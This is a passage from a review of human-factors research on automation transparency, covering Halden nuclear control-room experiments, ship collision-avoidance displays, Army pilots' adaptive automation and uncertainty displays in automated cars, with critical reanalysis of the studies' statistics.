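Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, a Norwegian meeting report, reproduces Jamieson's slides about the agent. Its task was to take the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power. When it encountered a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state until an operator pressed "Continue". One display divided the start-up procedure into sectors. Another used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current steps and any alarms. This was mostly Level 1 information in the SAT model, with little about the agent's reasoning.

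According to Berg (2013), in *Nye driftsformer i kjernekraft*, nine crews of three each completed eight scenarios. In four, they worked in the usual roles of reactor operator, turbine operator and shift supervisor. In the other four, they took new roles that made the three of them responsible for two plants. Each scenario began with simple faults whose symptoms pointed to the cause, and in this part the automation was always reliable. After a break, the crews faced complex failures with hidden causes and high time pressure, and the automation could be unreliable. The researchers also varied whether the automation interface was transparent and which overview displays the crews had.

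They recorded task performance, situation awareness, workload and the operators' ratings of their own performance, and interviewed each crew at the end. The first three rows of the table come from Jamieson's slides and the others from Berg.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall task performance | With and without the agent | No difference |
| Detection | With and without the agent | Worse with the agent |
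| Trust in the automation | Effect of the agent's displays | Higher |
| Situation awareness | Transparent and non-transparent interface | Higher with the transparent interface when crews worked in the new roles (p = 0.051) |
| Task performance | New and usual roles | Worse in the new roles (p = 0.005) |
| Workload | New and usual roles | Higher for the main operator (p < 0.001) and the work manager (p = 0.002) in the new roles |

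Only the results for trust and situation awareness concern transparency directly. The workload figures measure the strain of three people running two plants, so they do not show whether the transparent interface took more effort. The conditions with and without the agent differ in both the automation and its displays, so comparing them cannot show which made detection worse.

The awareness result is also weak. It is an interaction, meaning that the interface's effect differed between the two staffing arrangements, and it falls just short of significance. The test had 64 degrees of freedom for error, compared with 8 in the tests of staffing, so it seems to have treated the scenario runs as largely independent instead of comparing nine crews. If the interface helped some crews and not others, treating the runs this way makes the result look stronger than it is. With 8 degrees of freedom, the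 same test statistic would give p ≈ 0.08. Berg finds some support in a 1995 HAMMLAB experiment, in which awareness was also higher under a new staffing arrangement with new tools.

### Why the agent was different

Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers against assuming that a principle that works for components will also work for agents, though they do not reject transparency for agents. Skraaning and colleagues give a reason for this caution in their 2020 report, citing the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that "seeing-into" transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

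The poorer detection fits the overload explanation, but the awareness result does not. Overload should do the most harm when people are busiest. The main operators and work managers reported more workload when three people ran two plants, yet awareness in that condition was higher with the transparent interface. The displays may still have distracted crews without overloading them. They raised trust in the agent, and crews who trusted it more may have watched the plant less closely. Testing this would require detection scores from crews using the same agent with and without its displays.

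The location of the information could also explain the result. A crew looking at a pump can see a note about its interlock at the same time, but has to look away from the plant displays to read a separate display about an agent. The Halden designers gave the agent its own displays. To test whether this mattered, researchers could show the agent's next steps on the ordinary plant displays and compare that version with the original. If detection recovered, the problem would be the layout rather than the agent.

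Another possibility is that showing an agent's activity is not enough. Jamieson's slides distinguish automation as a machine, which designers need to make visible, from automation as an agent, which they also need to make directable, meaning that operators can influence what it does. The Halden operators generally liked the design and said that it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. But they found the strategy unclear when the agent paused, and they wanted more control. During a pause, the crew most needs to know what the agent has found, what it will do after "Continue" and whether they can change the plan. The displays were more useful for following a start-up that was going well. Jamieson suggested that operators might control the agent's autonomy, its speed and how it handles errors.

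Lack of practice probably contributed too. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the operators were used to controllers and interlocks, but not to automation that took active control of the whole plant. The Australian students needed practice before the fuller display improved their judgement, and crews who have four scenarios in each role may still be learning how to read the agent when the experiment ends. However, students learning an artificial task are a poor guide to how quickly professionals adapt to a new system.

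Nine crews may be too few to show a benefit. When each crew serves as its own comparison, a study of this size has an 80% chance of finding an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.1 times its standard deviation across crews, which is very large. The small sample could explain why the benefits did not reappear, but not the poorer detection, because the researchers did find that difference.

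The complaints about pauses and control are the most useful of these clues for a designer because they identify something specific that the displays did not provide, though they are still opinions from interviews. Experiment 3 cannot separate these explanations because it changed the type of automation, where the information appeared and the operators' familiarity with the system all at once.

### What realism adds and what it costs

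Licensed operators know how a plant behaves, so a display has to show them something they could not easily work out themselves. The Halden scenarios also had features that the military tasks in earlier sections mostly lacked, such as failures that hide each other, work shared among a crew and plant conditions that develop over time.

Results from licensed crews in realistic simulators can contradict laboratory predictions. Many human-factors researchers expect that the more a system automates, the worse people perform when it fails, because they have lost touch with the task. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for such cases in the 2009 data, using drops in awareness and performance, a process expert's ratings during the scenarios, video recordings and interviews. They identified 17 of 144 periods of operation as probable cases but concluded, after specialists had examined these, that the expected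 loss of performance was absent. In a published reply to Kaber, they argue more generally that human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

That conclusion depends partly on null results from small experiments and on experiments whose conditions are hard to define. In a 1998 experiment, three specialists classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify the classification by counting and timing what the automatic devices did, they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. The original researchers had deliberately let the level of automation vary with the scenarios, because the two go together in real plants. This made the experiment more realistic, but made it impossible to tell whether the automation or the scenario had caused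 a result.

Measuring reliance would be even harder, because estimating how often people catch the automation's errors requires many errors. A crew that completes eight long scenarios encounters only a few automation failures, and each is different.

Experimenters cannot easily recruit more licensed crews. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one licensed crew took part in HAMMLAB studies in 2022 and seven did in 2023. At that rate, repeating the 2009 experiment with nine new crews would take all the laboratory's crews for more than two years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to make up for the shortage by using novices, former licensed operators and other people who know the industry, in experiments that are less realistic but more controlled.

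### Later control-room studies

Later Halden work has looked more closely at automation that fails. Slides that the NRC published describe a test, reported in 2017, of a computerised procedure system. The system compares plant readings with the conditions in each step and shows a green tick if the plant meets a condition or a red cross if it does not. The researchers introduced both wrong ticks and wrong crosses, and participants noticed only the wrong crosses.

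A cross on a step that ought to be complete gives people a reason to check the reading themselves, whereas a tick lets them continue without checking. The pattern resembles the Australian finding that a fuller display helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. However, the participants in this test were unlicensed operators at a training centre, and licensed crews might have noticed more.

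For automation too complex to explain in full, Skraaning and colleagues also propose "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale that lets them justify what the automation does. They distinguish this from a full understanding of the automation's inner workings and from automation that stays invisible. A simplified rationale suits an agent better than a list of everything the agent is doing, but the idea is still a proposal, and they call for designers to validate such choices in realistic tests.

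Halden has moved its automation experiments to a smaller laboratory, where single operators work with a simulated small modular reactor. Skraaning says the aim is to study systemic failures, in which the automation causes problems through its interactions with the rest of the plant. For example, an agent may keep pursuing its goal because it has not detected a failed component, or two automatic systems may work against each other. IFE (2024), the institute that operates the Halden project, lists a second experiment on these failures in its programme for a May 2025 meeting, along with a paper by Jamieson and Skraaning called "Reviewing and Rethinking Automation Transparency".

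Systemic failures are hard to spot on the kind of display the 2009 crews used. If the agent has not detected the failed component, a display of its plan will show the start-up proceeding normally. To notice the problem, the crew would have to compare the agent's progress with the plant's readings, much as the Australian students had to check the map for a storm that the Recommender had left out.

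## Workload among ship navigators and Army pilots

The Halden experiments did not settle whether displays about an agent add to a crew's workload. Two later experiments with professionals compared workload with more and less transparency, and the researchers drew opposite conclusions. In Norway, ship navigators understood an autonomous system better when they saw more of how it worked, and their workload did not rise. In the United States, Army researchers concluded that a transparent display increased pilots' workload, and they advised designers to hide such displays by default.

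### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Shipping companies hope to run ships that steer themselves, with people in control centres ashore ready to take over. A supervisor there would have to judge whether the ship's software has noticed a possible collision and whether its planned manoeuvre will work. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues describe how they designed displays for this job. They had already studied navigators' work to list what a supervisor might need to know. They expected that showing it all at once would overload the supervisor, but that showing only single items might not explain the system's reasoning, so they sorted the information into layers.

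The first layer shows the system's decision, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. The later layers show the analysis behind that decision and then the data behind the analysis. The table shows the designs for a ship that is meeting another head-on.

| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decision | The ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, a label showing that it will give way, and its current and next actions, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard |
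| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, the directions in which the ship can manoeuvre, and the factors behind its choice of a safe speed |
| Input data | Identifiers and types for all the ships detected, and the status of the sensors |

Unlike the SAT model, these designs include a projection, the ship's planned track, in even the display with the least information, so every navigator can see where the ship is meant to go next.

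The researchers also built traffic situations in a desktop simulator and had independent navigators judge how realistic they were. In easy situations, the ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, while in complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy ruled out some manoeuvres. None of the situations included bad weather or technical failures, and the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel.

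In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's information in 16 situations. The four levels of transparency differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), describes these results as effects on awareness and on task performance, which was slower, but not on workload.

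Van de Merwe and colleagues' finding on workload is more convincing than the similar one from the squad-robot experiment. Complex traffic increased workload at every level of transparency, so their measure could detect at least one real difference in difficulty. Transparency may still have had an effect too small to detect with 34 participants, but it was probably smaller than the effect of an obstructed escape route.

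Complex traffic also lowered awareness overall, but navigators who saw more of the system's reasoning understood it about as well in complex traffic as in easy traffic. They may have read the answers off the screen, as the squad-robot participants could when the display showed hazard zones. Even so, the result shows that navigators found the system's reasoning hard to work out for themselves in complex traffic, which is when a supervisor is most likely to need it.

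According to the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a summary of van de Merwe's thesis, transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. This is plausible, but the experiment tested how well navigators interpreted the system, and a navigator who understands a plan may still fail to notice that it is a bad one. To test whether navigators intervene at the right times, researchers would have to include some faulty plans and let navigators overrule them.

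Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested several transparency layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, using SAGAT questions to measure situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A supervisor who becomes passive may well report a low workload, so an unchanged workload score is reassuring only if she is still evaluating the plan.

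### Pilots with four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when a person seems overloaded and returns them when they seem to have too little to do. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They had to press a button within five seconds when one of four lights came on, set a radio when they heard their call sign, use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and run pumps to keep two fuel tanks near a set level. The software could take over any of these tasks. It was designed to score about 80% on three tasks and 85% on the joystick task, which is similar to or slightly better than a novice's performance.

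A real adaptive system might estimate workload from the pilot's heartbeat or eye movements. Vogl and colleagues consider such estimates too noisy to use yet, so they calculated workload with IMPRINT, a model that scores how much simultaneous tasks interfere. The program had the scenario in advance, so it could also project workload five seconds ahead. The software chose a task to take over when the score passed an upper threshold, and one to hand back when it fell below a lower threshold.

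The researchers varied two features of this system:

- **Display.** The transparent version had an extra panel with the estimated workload, the two thresholds, and controls for adjusting how the software made its choices. The opaque version hid the panel and left only an on/off switch for each task.
- **Handoff.** In the voluntary version, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the software, or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. In the forced version, the software made the change itself and the pilot could not reverse it.

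Every pilot completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds and filled in the NASA-TLX after each session. The researchers also recorded heart activity, pupil size, eye movements and task scores, and paused the simulation to ask SAGAT questions.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and reduced the pilots' understanding of the situation (comprehension) and their ability to predict it (projection) (p = .005, η² = .29). Both effects are large, as measured by η², the share of variation that an effect accounts for. The display did not reliably change trust (p = .098). The researchers rated the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs as the worst.

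The averages in their report support only part of this. In the table below, higher task scores are better. The p-values are for the difference between the two displays, and the researchers corrected them for the number of tests.

| Measure | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, voluntary | Opaque, forced | Transparent, forced | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 | .77 |
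| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | .56 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | < .001 |
| Score for watching the lights | 66.6 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 | .001 |
| Radio score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 | .56 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | .006 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 | < .001 |

Pilots did not report a higher workload with the transparent display on either scale. Averaged over the two handoff methods, NASA-TLX scores differed by less than half a point between the displays. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the score for watching the lights differed significantly. Both appear to have been better with the transparent display, and the conclusion about workload rests mainly on them.

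The confusion probably arose because the researchers reversed the sign of every performance score so that a higher number would always mean more workload. In their text, they seem to interpret the reversed scores as if higher still meant better performance. The projection scores were not reversed, but there too the text does not match the averages. The researchers write that the opaque display improved projection, although scores were about twice as high with the transparent one. Elsewhere in the report, they say that transparency supports projection.

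If the column labels were wrong instead, with the opaque and transparent results swapped, the text would be correct about multitasking, the lights and projection. But comprehension would then be higher with the transparent display, which contradicts the text. Comprehension and projection moved in opposite directions under either labelling, so the transparent display cannot have lowered both.

Vogl and colleagues reduced their ten workload measures to seven components and tested whether the displays differed on them. A test's degrees of freedom reflect how many quantities it compares and how much data it has, so a test of seven components with 24 pilots would have 7 and 17. They report 1 and 23, which fit a test of one combined score per pilot. A combined score can show that the two displays produced different results, but the direction of the difference depends on how the researchers weighted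 and signed the score's parts. The p-value of .002 is therefore good evidence that the panel changed something, but not that it made the pilots' work harder.

### When the automation asked first

Vogl and colleagues also found that the display's effect on workload depended on the handoff method (p = .006). In their discussion, they write that workload was highest when pilots had both the panel to read and the software's suggestions to consider, and that with forced handoffs it was about the same with or without the panel. In their conclusion, however, they list raised workload among the faults of the transparent display with forced handoffs. None of the ten individual measures showed a significant interaction between display and handoff method after correction, and the average NASA-TLX score was lowest in the condition they described as having the highest workload.

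The interactions for awareness are clearer. The panel made little difference to comprehension when the automation asked before taking over, but when it took over without asking, comprehension fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with the panel (p = .042 for the interaction). The panel also improved projection more when the automation took over without asking (p = .012). Perhaps pilots whose tasks could change at any moment watched the panel to predict the next change and lost track of what had already happened. This would fit both results, but the researchers did not test it.

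The scores also depend on what the SAGAT questions covered. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. A pilot who had flipped the switches herself should remember this more easily than one whose tasks had changed without her involvement. This may partly explain why voluntary handoffs raised average comprehension from about 0.64 to 0.84. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. This tests whether a pilot was keeping track of time in the experiment, but it has little to do with predicting the state of an aircraft.

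The type of handoff, forced or voluntary, had a clearer effect on trust than the display did (p = .002). Pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks when the software had asked before taking them, which the researchers interpret as better calibrated trust. On individual measures, the difference was significant only for the fuel task (p = .049). With the transparent display, pilots spent 33% of their looking time on that task while it was automated after a forced handoff, compared with 14% after a voluntary one. Watching it closely may have been sensible, since the software made mistakes and the pilots could not take the task back. To show that trust was better calibrated, the researchers would need evidence that pilots checked more often when the software was performing badly.

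The panel also did not make pilots feel that they understood the automation better. They rated their understanding at about 5.0 on a seven-point scale with the panel and 5.1 without it.

### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies disagree less about workload than their conclusions suggest. The navigators' workload did not change with transparency, and neither did the pilots' own ratings. The conclusions differ because the Army researchers used a combined score, which includes task performance and an estimate that the IMPRINT software calculates from the mix of tasks, not from the pilot. The published data directly support only this explanation. However, the settings were also very different, as the table shows, so the same amount of extra information could well have had different effects.

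| | Navigators | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Interpreting the system's plan | Four manual tasks at once |
| Subject of the added information | The ship, its manoeuvre and the traffic | The pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff |
| Time pressure | Researchers measured how long understanding took | Lights, radio calls and a drifting target set the pace |
| Role of the automation | Planned a manoeuvre for the navigator to interpret | Suggested a handoff or imposed one |

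The navigators' task was to read the display, whereas the pilots had to look away from other tasks to read the panel. Eye tracking suggests that they did. With the panel on screen, pilots looked back less often at the drifting target (p = .009) and the fuel tanks (p = .025). Their scores on those two tasks hardly changed, so the panel seems to have taken attention they could spare. It might hurt performance more when a pilot has no attention to spare, but this experiment did not vary the number of tasks.

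The navigator experiment did not test this either, so the idea that transparency adds workload only when operators have several tasks is still conjecture. The Australian experiment is some evidence against a simple version of it, since students doing two tasks at once still used advice better with the fuller display. Their display concerned the decision they had to make, while the Army panel contained nothing that would help a pilot tune a radio or balance fuel tanks. Whether the added information helps with one of the operator's tasks may matter more than how many tasks the operator has. Researchers could test this by giving pilots a panel of the same size that showed, for example, which pump the software was going to open and why.

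Pacing could also make extra reading affect the two groups differently. The navigators took longer to understand the system when they saw its reasoning. A pilot cannot stop the circle from drifting while she reads, so extra reading has to take attention from another task or require more effort. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with transparency in time-critical work for a similar reason. Navigators usually have time for slower reading when the ship plans in six-minute steps, but they may not when it detects a small boat at close range.

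The Army data provide little support for the pacing explanation. If the panel had left pilots short of time, they should have missed more of the lights that went out after five seconds. Instead, they scored slightly higher at watching the lights with the panel, at least on the more plausible reading of the averages. A proper test would give two groups the same panel and let only one of them pause the simulation to read it.

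Only the Army researchers varied whether the automation asked before taking over a task or took it over without asking. Their results show that the handoff method affected comprehension, but not that it explains the disagreement about workload, because the interaction on workload appeared only in the combined score. Neither handoff method closely matches the navigators' system, which planned to act but did not require the navigators to accept a suggestion or give up a task they were already doing.

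The Army panel also differed in including controls for adjusting the automation, so the transparent version gave pilots more to operate as well as more to read. If the panel did increase workload, the researchers could not tell whether the graph, the thresholds or the controls were responsible.

### Hiding detail by default

Vogl and colleagues advise Army aviation to use opaque displays with voluntary handoffs during demanding phases of flight, such as flying close to the ground or in poor visibility. They would reserve transparent displays for training and rehearsal, or let pilots call them up. The advice has some intuitive appeal, because a cockpit has limited space and a pilot in difficulty has little use for a graph of her own workload. But it depends on a workload result whose direction is doubtful and a projection result that seems to be the opposite of what Vogl and colleagues describe.

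The study also did not test the on-request panel it recommends. The panel was either always visible or never visible. The Australian students were no more accurate when they could call up extra detail than when it was always on screen. Pilots might do better at choosing when to look, since they have more experience of managing their attention. But they might also be least likely to ask for an explanation when they most need one, because asking takes attention too.

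The opaque display left out only the basis for the software's choices. Pilots still had a switch for each task, and in the voluntary version a change of colour showed them what the software proposed. A designer who took the advice to mean hiding what the automation was doing would go well beyond the experiment, and could repeat Boeing's mistake with MCAS. The researchers say that forced takeovers, which they would reserve for emergencies such as an imminent collision, should come with a clear justification and a quick way to regain control.

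The simulator also limits how far the results apply to flying. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe it as an aviation-like platform with simplified tasks that people without pilot training can easily learn. That makes it useful for research, but it also means that the participants' 2,590 flight hours gave them little special knowledge to apply to the panel. The four tasks have no shared purpose, so a pilot cannot use information about one to understand another, as she could if low fuel affected her choice of route. The simulator has no motion, no fellow crew members and no danger from mistakes. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for tests in better simulators and in aircraft.

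The simulated workload estimate may have favoured the opaque display. It came from a model that knew which tasks were coming, so the pilots had little need to check it, and checking is one of the main reasons to show an estimate. A real system would have to infer workload from noisy signals and could mistake a pulse raised by heat or physical effort for mental overload. If it then tried to take over the radio, a pilot who could see its estimate might recognise the mistake, while one who saw only a red switch would have to guess why it was intervening.

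Practice may matter too, as it did for the Australian students. The pilots had four short practice runs and then ten minutes with each version. A panel that distracts pilots on their first day may need only a glance after a month, or they may have stopped looking at it by then.

The evidence for having the automation ask before taking over a task is stronger than the evidence for hiding the panel that shows its reasoning. Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension with both displays, and pilots scored much better on the radio task when they controlled the handoffs (p < .001). Some of that improvement might come from the software itself, since pilots who could choose may have given it the radio task at the right moments. A designer could adopt voluntary handoffs and keep the panel, because the experiment gives no good reason to think that they work only when the panel is hidden.

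## Cars that show how uncertain they are

Unlike the Army pilots, who stayed busy whether or not the software was helping them, a driver in a highly automated car has almost nothing to do, and then may have to resume driving within seconds. Most of the research concerns conditional automation, in which the car steers and controls its own speed. The driver may do something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues divide the takeover into stages in which the driver looks back at the road, takes in the traffic and chooses a response, and moves her hands and feet to the controls before she acts. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 31 metres for every second this takes.

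A driver relies on an automated car by leaving it in control and looking elsewhere. She relies on it well if she is watching the road when the car nears the limits of what it can handle. Hit rates and correct rejection rates can't measure this, because the car gives her no recommendations to accept or reject. A display of the car's uncertainty could prompt her to look up early, but if it is on the dashboard, she has to take her eyes off the road to read it.

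### Uncertainty on the dashboard

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had people do other tasks in a simulator while the car drove itself. Some drivers saw a schematic face with an uncertain expression on the instrument panel in unclear situations. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision (the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed). They were also more aware of the situation, knew more about the automation's fallibility and trusted it more.

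*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment, by Helldin and others in 2013, which showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. People who saw the bars looked away from the road and worked on other tasks for longer than people who did not, yet they took back control faster. Car makers would hope for this result, since much of the appeal of an automated car is being free to do something else.

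Kunze and colleagues then ran their own experiment and found a drawback. They had 34 people sit in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. The drive included intermittent fog, which the researchers chose because it interferes with the sensors of automated cars. A comparison group had no uncertainty display. The other group saw an animated heartbeat with a number beside it, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

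Near the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before the two would have collided. Another vehicle was passing on the right, so drivers had to know what was beside them as well as ahead.

| Measure | Heartbeat display | No display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | 0.032 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | 0.010 |
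| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | Not significant |
| Correct answers to SAGAT questions | More | Fewer | 0.037 |
| Effort rating | Higher | Lower | < 0.001 |

Drivers with the display stayed further from a crash and swerved less sharply, although they did not react significantly faster. They probably knew more about the traffic when they were asked to take over, and so chose a better manoeuvre. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each person took over only once. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in time to collision, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

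Lower trust was the better outcome here. During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked people how much they trusted the car to drive safely, as a percentage. As the fog thickened, people with the display trusted the car less and completed fewer search tasks, while trust stayed about the same among people without it. In the last 40 seconds before the request, the share of looking time that people with the display spent on the road was about 22 percentage points higher than in the earlier clear stretch, while the comparison group's share hardly changed.

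People with the heartbeat display took over more safely but completed fewer search tasks than the others, even in clear air. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, and they disliked having to keep watching it for changes. According to the abstract, the display significantly increased workload, but effort was the only workload scale that differed significantly. Frustration did not, so reminders of the car's limits do not seem to have made people uneasy.

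Part of the benefit may have come from learning that fog could make the car fail. Both groups learned beforehand that the car could fail, but only the heartbeat display linked failure to fog. The comparison group could have seen the fog by looking up, but may not have known that it affected the sensors. A sentence in the instructions might have taught them this without giving them another screen to watch. Testing this would take a third group that received the explanation but no display.

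Beller and colleagues' finding of higher trust need not contradict Kunze and colleagues' result. Drivers may trust a car more overall if it signals uncertainty, because they know when they can safely look away, but trust it less while the signal is on. A single overall rating measures the first kind of trust, and ratings repeated during the drive measure the second.

### Showing the limits or warning at the limit

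Most cars alert the driver only when the automation needs help, which is simpler than continuously showing how close it is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee (2006) describe a continuous display they built for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap from the vehicle ahead, in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*. The cruise control in their study could use only a third of the car's braking power, so it could not keep the gap if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

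The display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. It moved down as the gap shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the car closed in faster. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the car was catching up, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking, so a driver could see the shape approach them before the system reached those limits.

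Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, half of them with the display. In heavy traffic, those with the display braked sooner and more often when the vehicle ahead exceeded the system's limits. They had no collisions, while the other group had five. Seppelt and Lee give p = 0.025, but their test is unreliable with so few events. An exact calculation gives about 0.06, and even that assumes that having one crash did not make a driver more likely to have another. The braking data are stronger evidence. Drivers without the display took longer to brake when the failures were more severe, while drivers with it took about the same time regardless.

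The display also seemed to make driving less demanding. Throughout the drive, people listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, drivers with the display answered just as accurately as drivers without it, and faster, taking 2.9 seconds on average compared with 4.1 (p = 0.033). In traffic the difference was similar but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

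Kunze and colleagues' drivers did worse at their second task when they had a display, while Seppelt and Lee's did better. Much of this difference is probably due to the tasks. Searching a tablet needs the eyes, so it competes with a dashboard display, whereas listening to restaurant reviews does not. The displays also showed different information. Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape helped drivers keep a safe distance, which they had to do anyway, and it made their following distance more consistent even when they drove without cruise control. Some of its benefit therefore came from better information about the traffic, not about the automation.

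The display did not help in the rain, where the system failed because its radar lost the vehicle ahead. The shape on the display faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and froze when the radar lost its signal. Seppelt and Lee think that the fading was a poor cue and made the freezing harder to see. Most drivers used the system little in the rain, with or without the display, so they met few failures where the display could have helped. They were also looking at the road and could see the weather. By contrast, the people who benefited from a signal about fog in Kunze and colleagues' experiment were looking at a tablet.

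Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers might work better than warning them, but they had compared their display only with no display. They compared informing with warning in a later study of 48 drivers, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019). Drivers with continuous information about the cruise control relied on it more appropriately than drivers with warnings alone, responded more often before a failure became serious, and understood the system better. In a second experiment, a display that combined sight and sound worked better than one that used sight or sound alone.

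Itoh (2008) tried a "deceleration meter" that showed the hardest braking of the last several seconds, so that after a sharp slowdown drivers could see how close the cruise control had come to its limit. In a simulator, drivers who used it were not slow to react when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, even when the collision warning failed to appear. Drivers can read the meter once the danger has passed, so it does not distract them during an emergency.

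### An early signal and a silent failure

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, compared the two approaches in a simulated self-steering car. Sixty people answered trivia questions on a tablet during a 40-minute drive. Six times the car lost track of a lane marking, drifted towards the shoulder and issued a takeover request with a sound and a red steering-wheel icon. One group received only this request. A second group also had a "confidence bar", which went from green to yellow five seconds before the request. A third group had the bar and also heard a chime when it turned yellow.

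Both groups with the bar looked up sooner after the request than the group without it. The group with the chime also took over sooner than the group without the bar (p = 0.009) and the group with the silent bar (p = 0.003). Gaspar and colleagues write that the silent bar produced quicker takeovers than no bar, but they do not report a significant difference between the two. The silent bar apparently gave little help to people who were looking at a tablet.

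They call the bar continuous feedback, but it had only three settings, so it was closer to Wiczorek and Manzey's graded alarms than to Seppelt and Lee's moving shape. Drivers who heard the chime also had five seconds' more notice that something might be wrong, and an ordinary warning that sounded five seconds earlier might have worked as well. However, earlier warnings are wrong more often. In this experiment, only six of the bar's ten changes to yellow led to a takeover request, and no failure followed the other four.

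Drivers who had only the takeover request reported more trust in the car and more comfort with it than the other groups did. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the other groups' lower trust may have been better calibrated. Their suggestion is reasonable because the car failed eight times in 40 minutes, but they did not ask about trust during the drive.

In the other two failures, the car drifted out of its lane in the same way, but the bar stayed green and no request followed. Only one of the 60 drivers corrected the car in time in both failures. Afterwards, the drivers rated how likely they would have been to take over without an alert. Their average answer was close to the middle of the scale, which means many of them greatly overestimated how well they were watching.

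In Kunze and colleagues' study, the heartbeat display never showed low uncertainty when the car failed, because the failure came when the displayed uncertainty was at its highest. If a car failed in clear air while the display showed 50 beats per minute, a driver who had learned to look away at that reading might be worse off than one with no display. Gaspar and colleagues' report does not show whether this happens, because it does not break down the silent failures by group. It does show that people provide little protection when a failure gives them no reason to look up.

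### Signals at the edge of attention

If much of the burden of an uncertainty display comes from reading it, one remedy is a signal that people can notice without looking straight at it, such as a light at the edge of vision, a sound or a vibration. Kunze and colleagues recommended these peripheral displays after seeing how often drivers checked the heartbeat. In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) concluded that relying on a visual display weakens the benefits of showing uncertainty, and he then developed a peripheral one. Gaspar and colleagues' experiment with a chime and Seppelt and Lee's later study of a combined display also support adding sound. Seppelt and Lee designed their sound to be continuous and unobtrusive, whereas a chime interrupts people.

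A car can also show its uncertainty where the driver is already looking. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested this in a simulated automated car, where people watched videos on a head-up display, which projects an image into the driver's forward view. The display showed a bar indicating the car's uncertainty next to the video, paused the video when the car was uncertain, or did both. According to Seeing Machines' summary of the study (2026), pausing the video led people to spend some of their attention monitoring the driving. The study measured where people looked and how usable the designs were.

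Looking at the road sooner does not guarantee a better takeover. In another part of Gaspar and colleagues' experiment, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before half of the takeover requests. With the blackout, people looked up sooner (p < 0.001) but took over later (p = 0.003). The unexplained blank screen may have puzzled them, and a pause that drivers know to mean uncertainty might work better.

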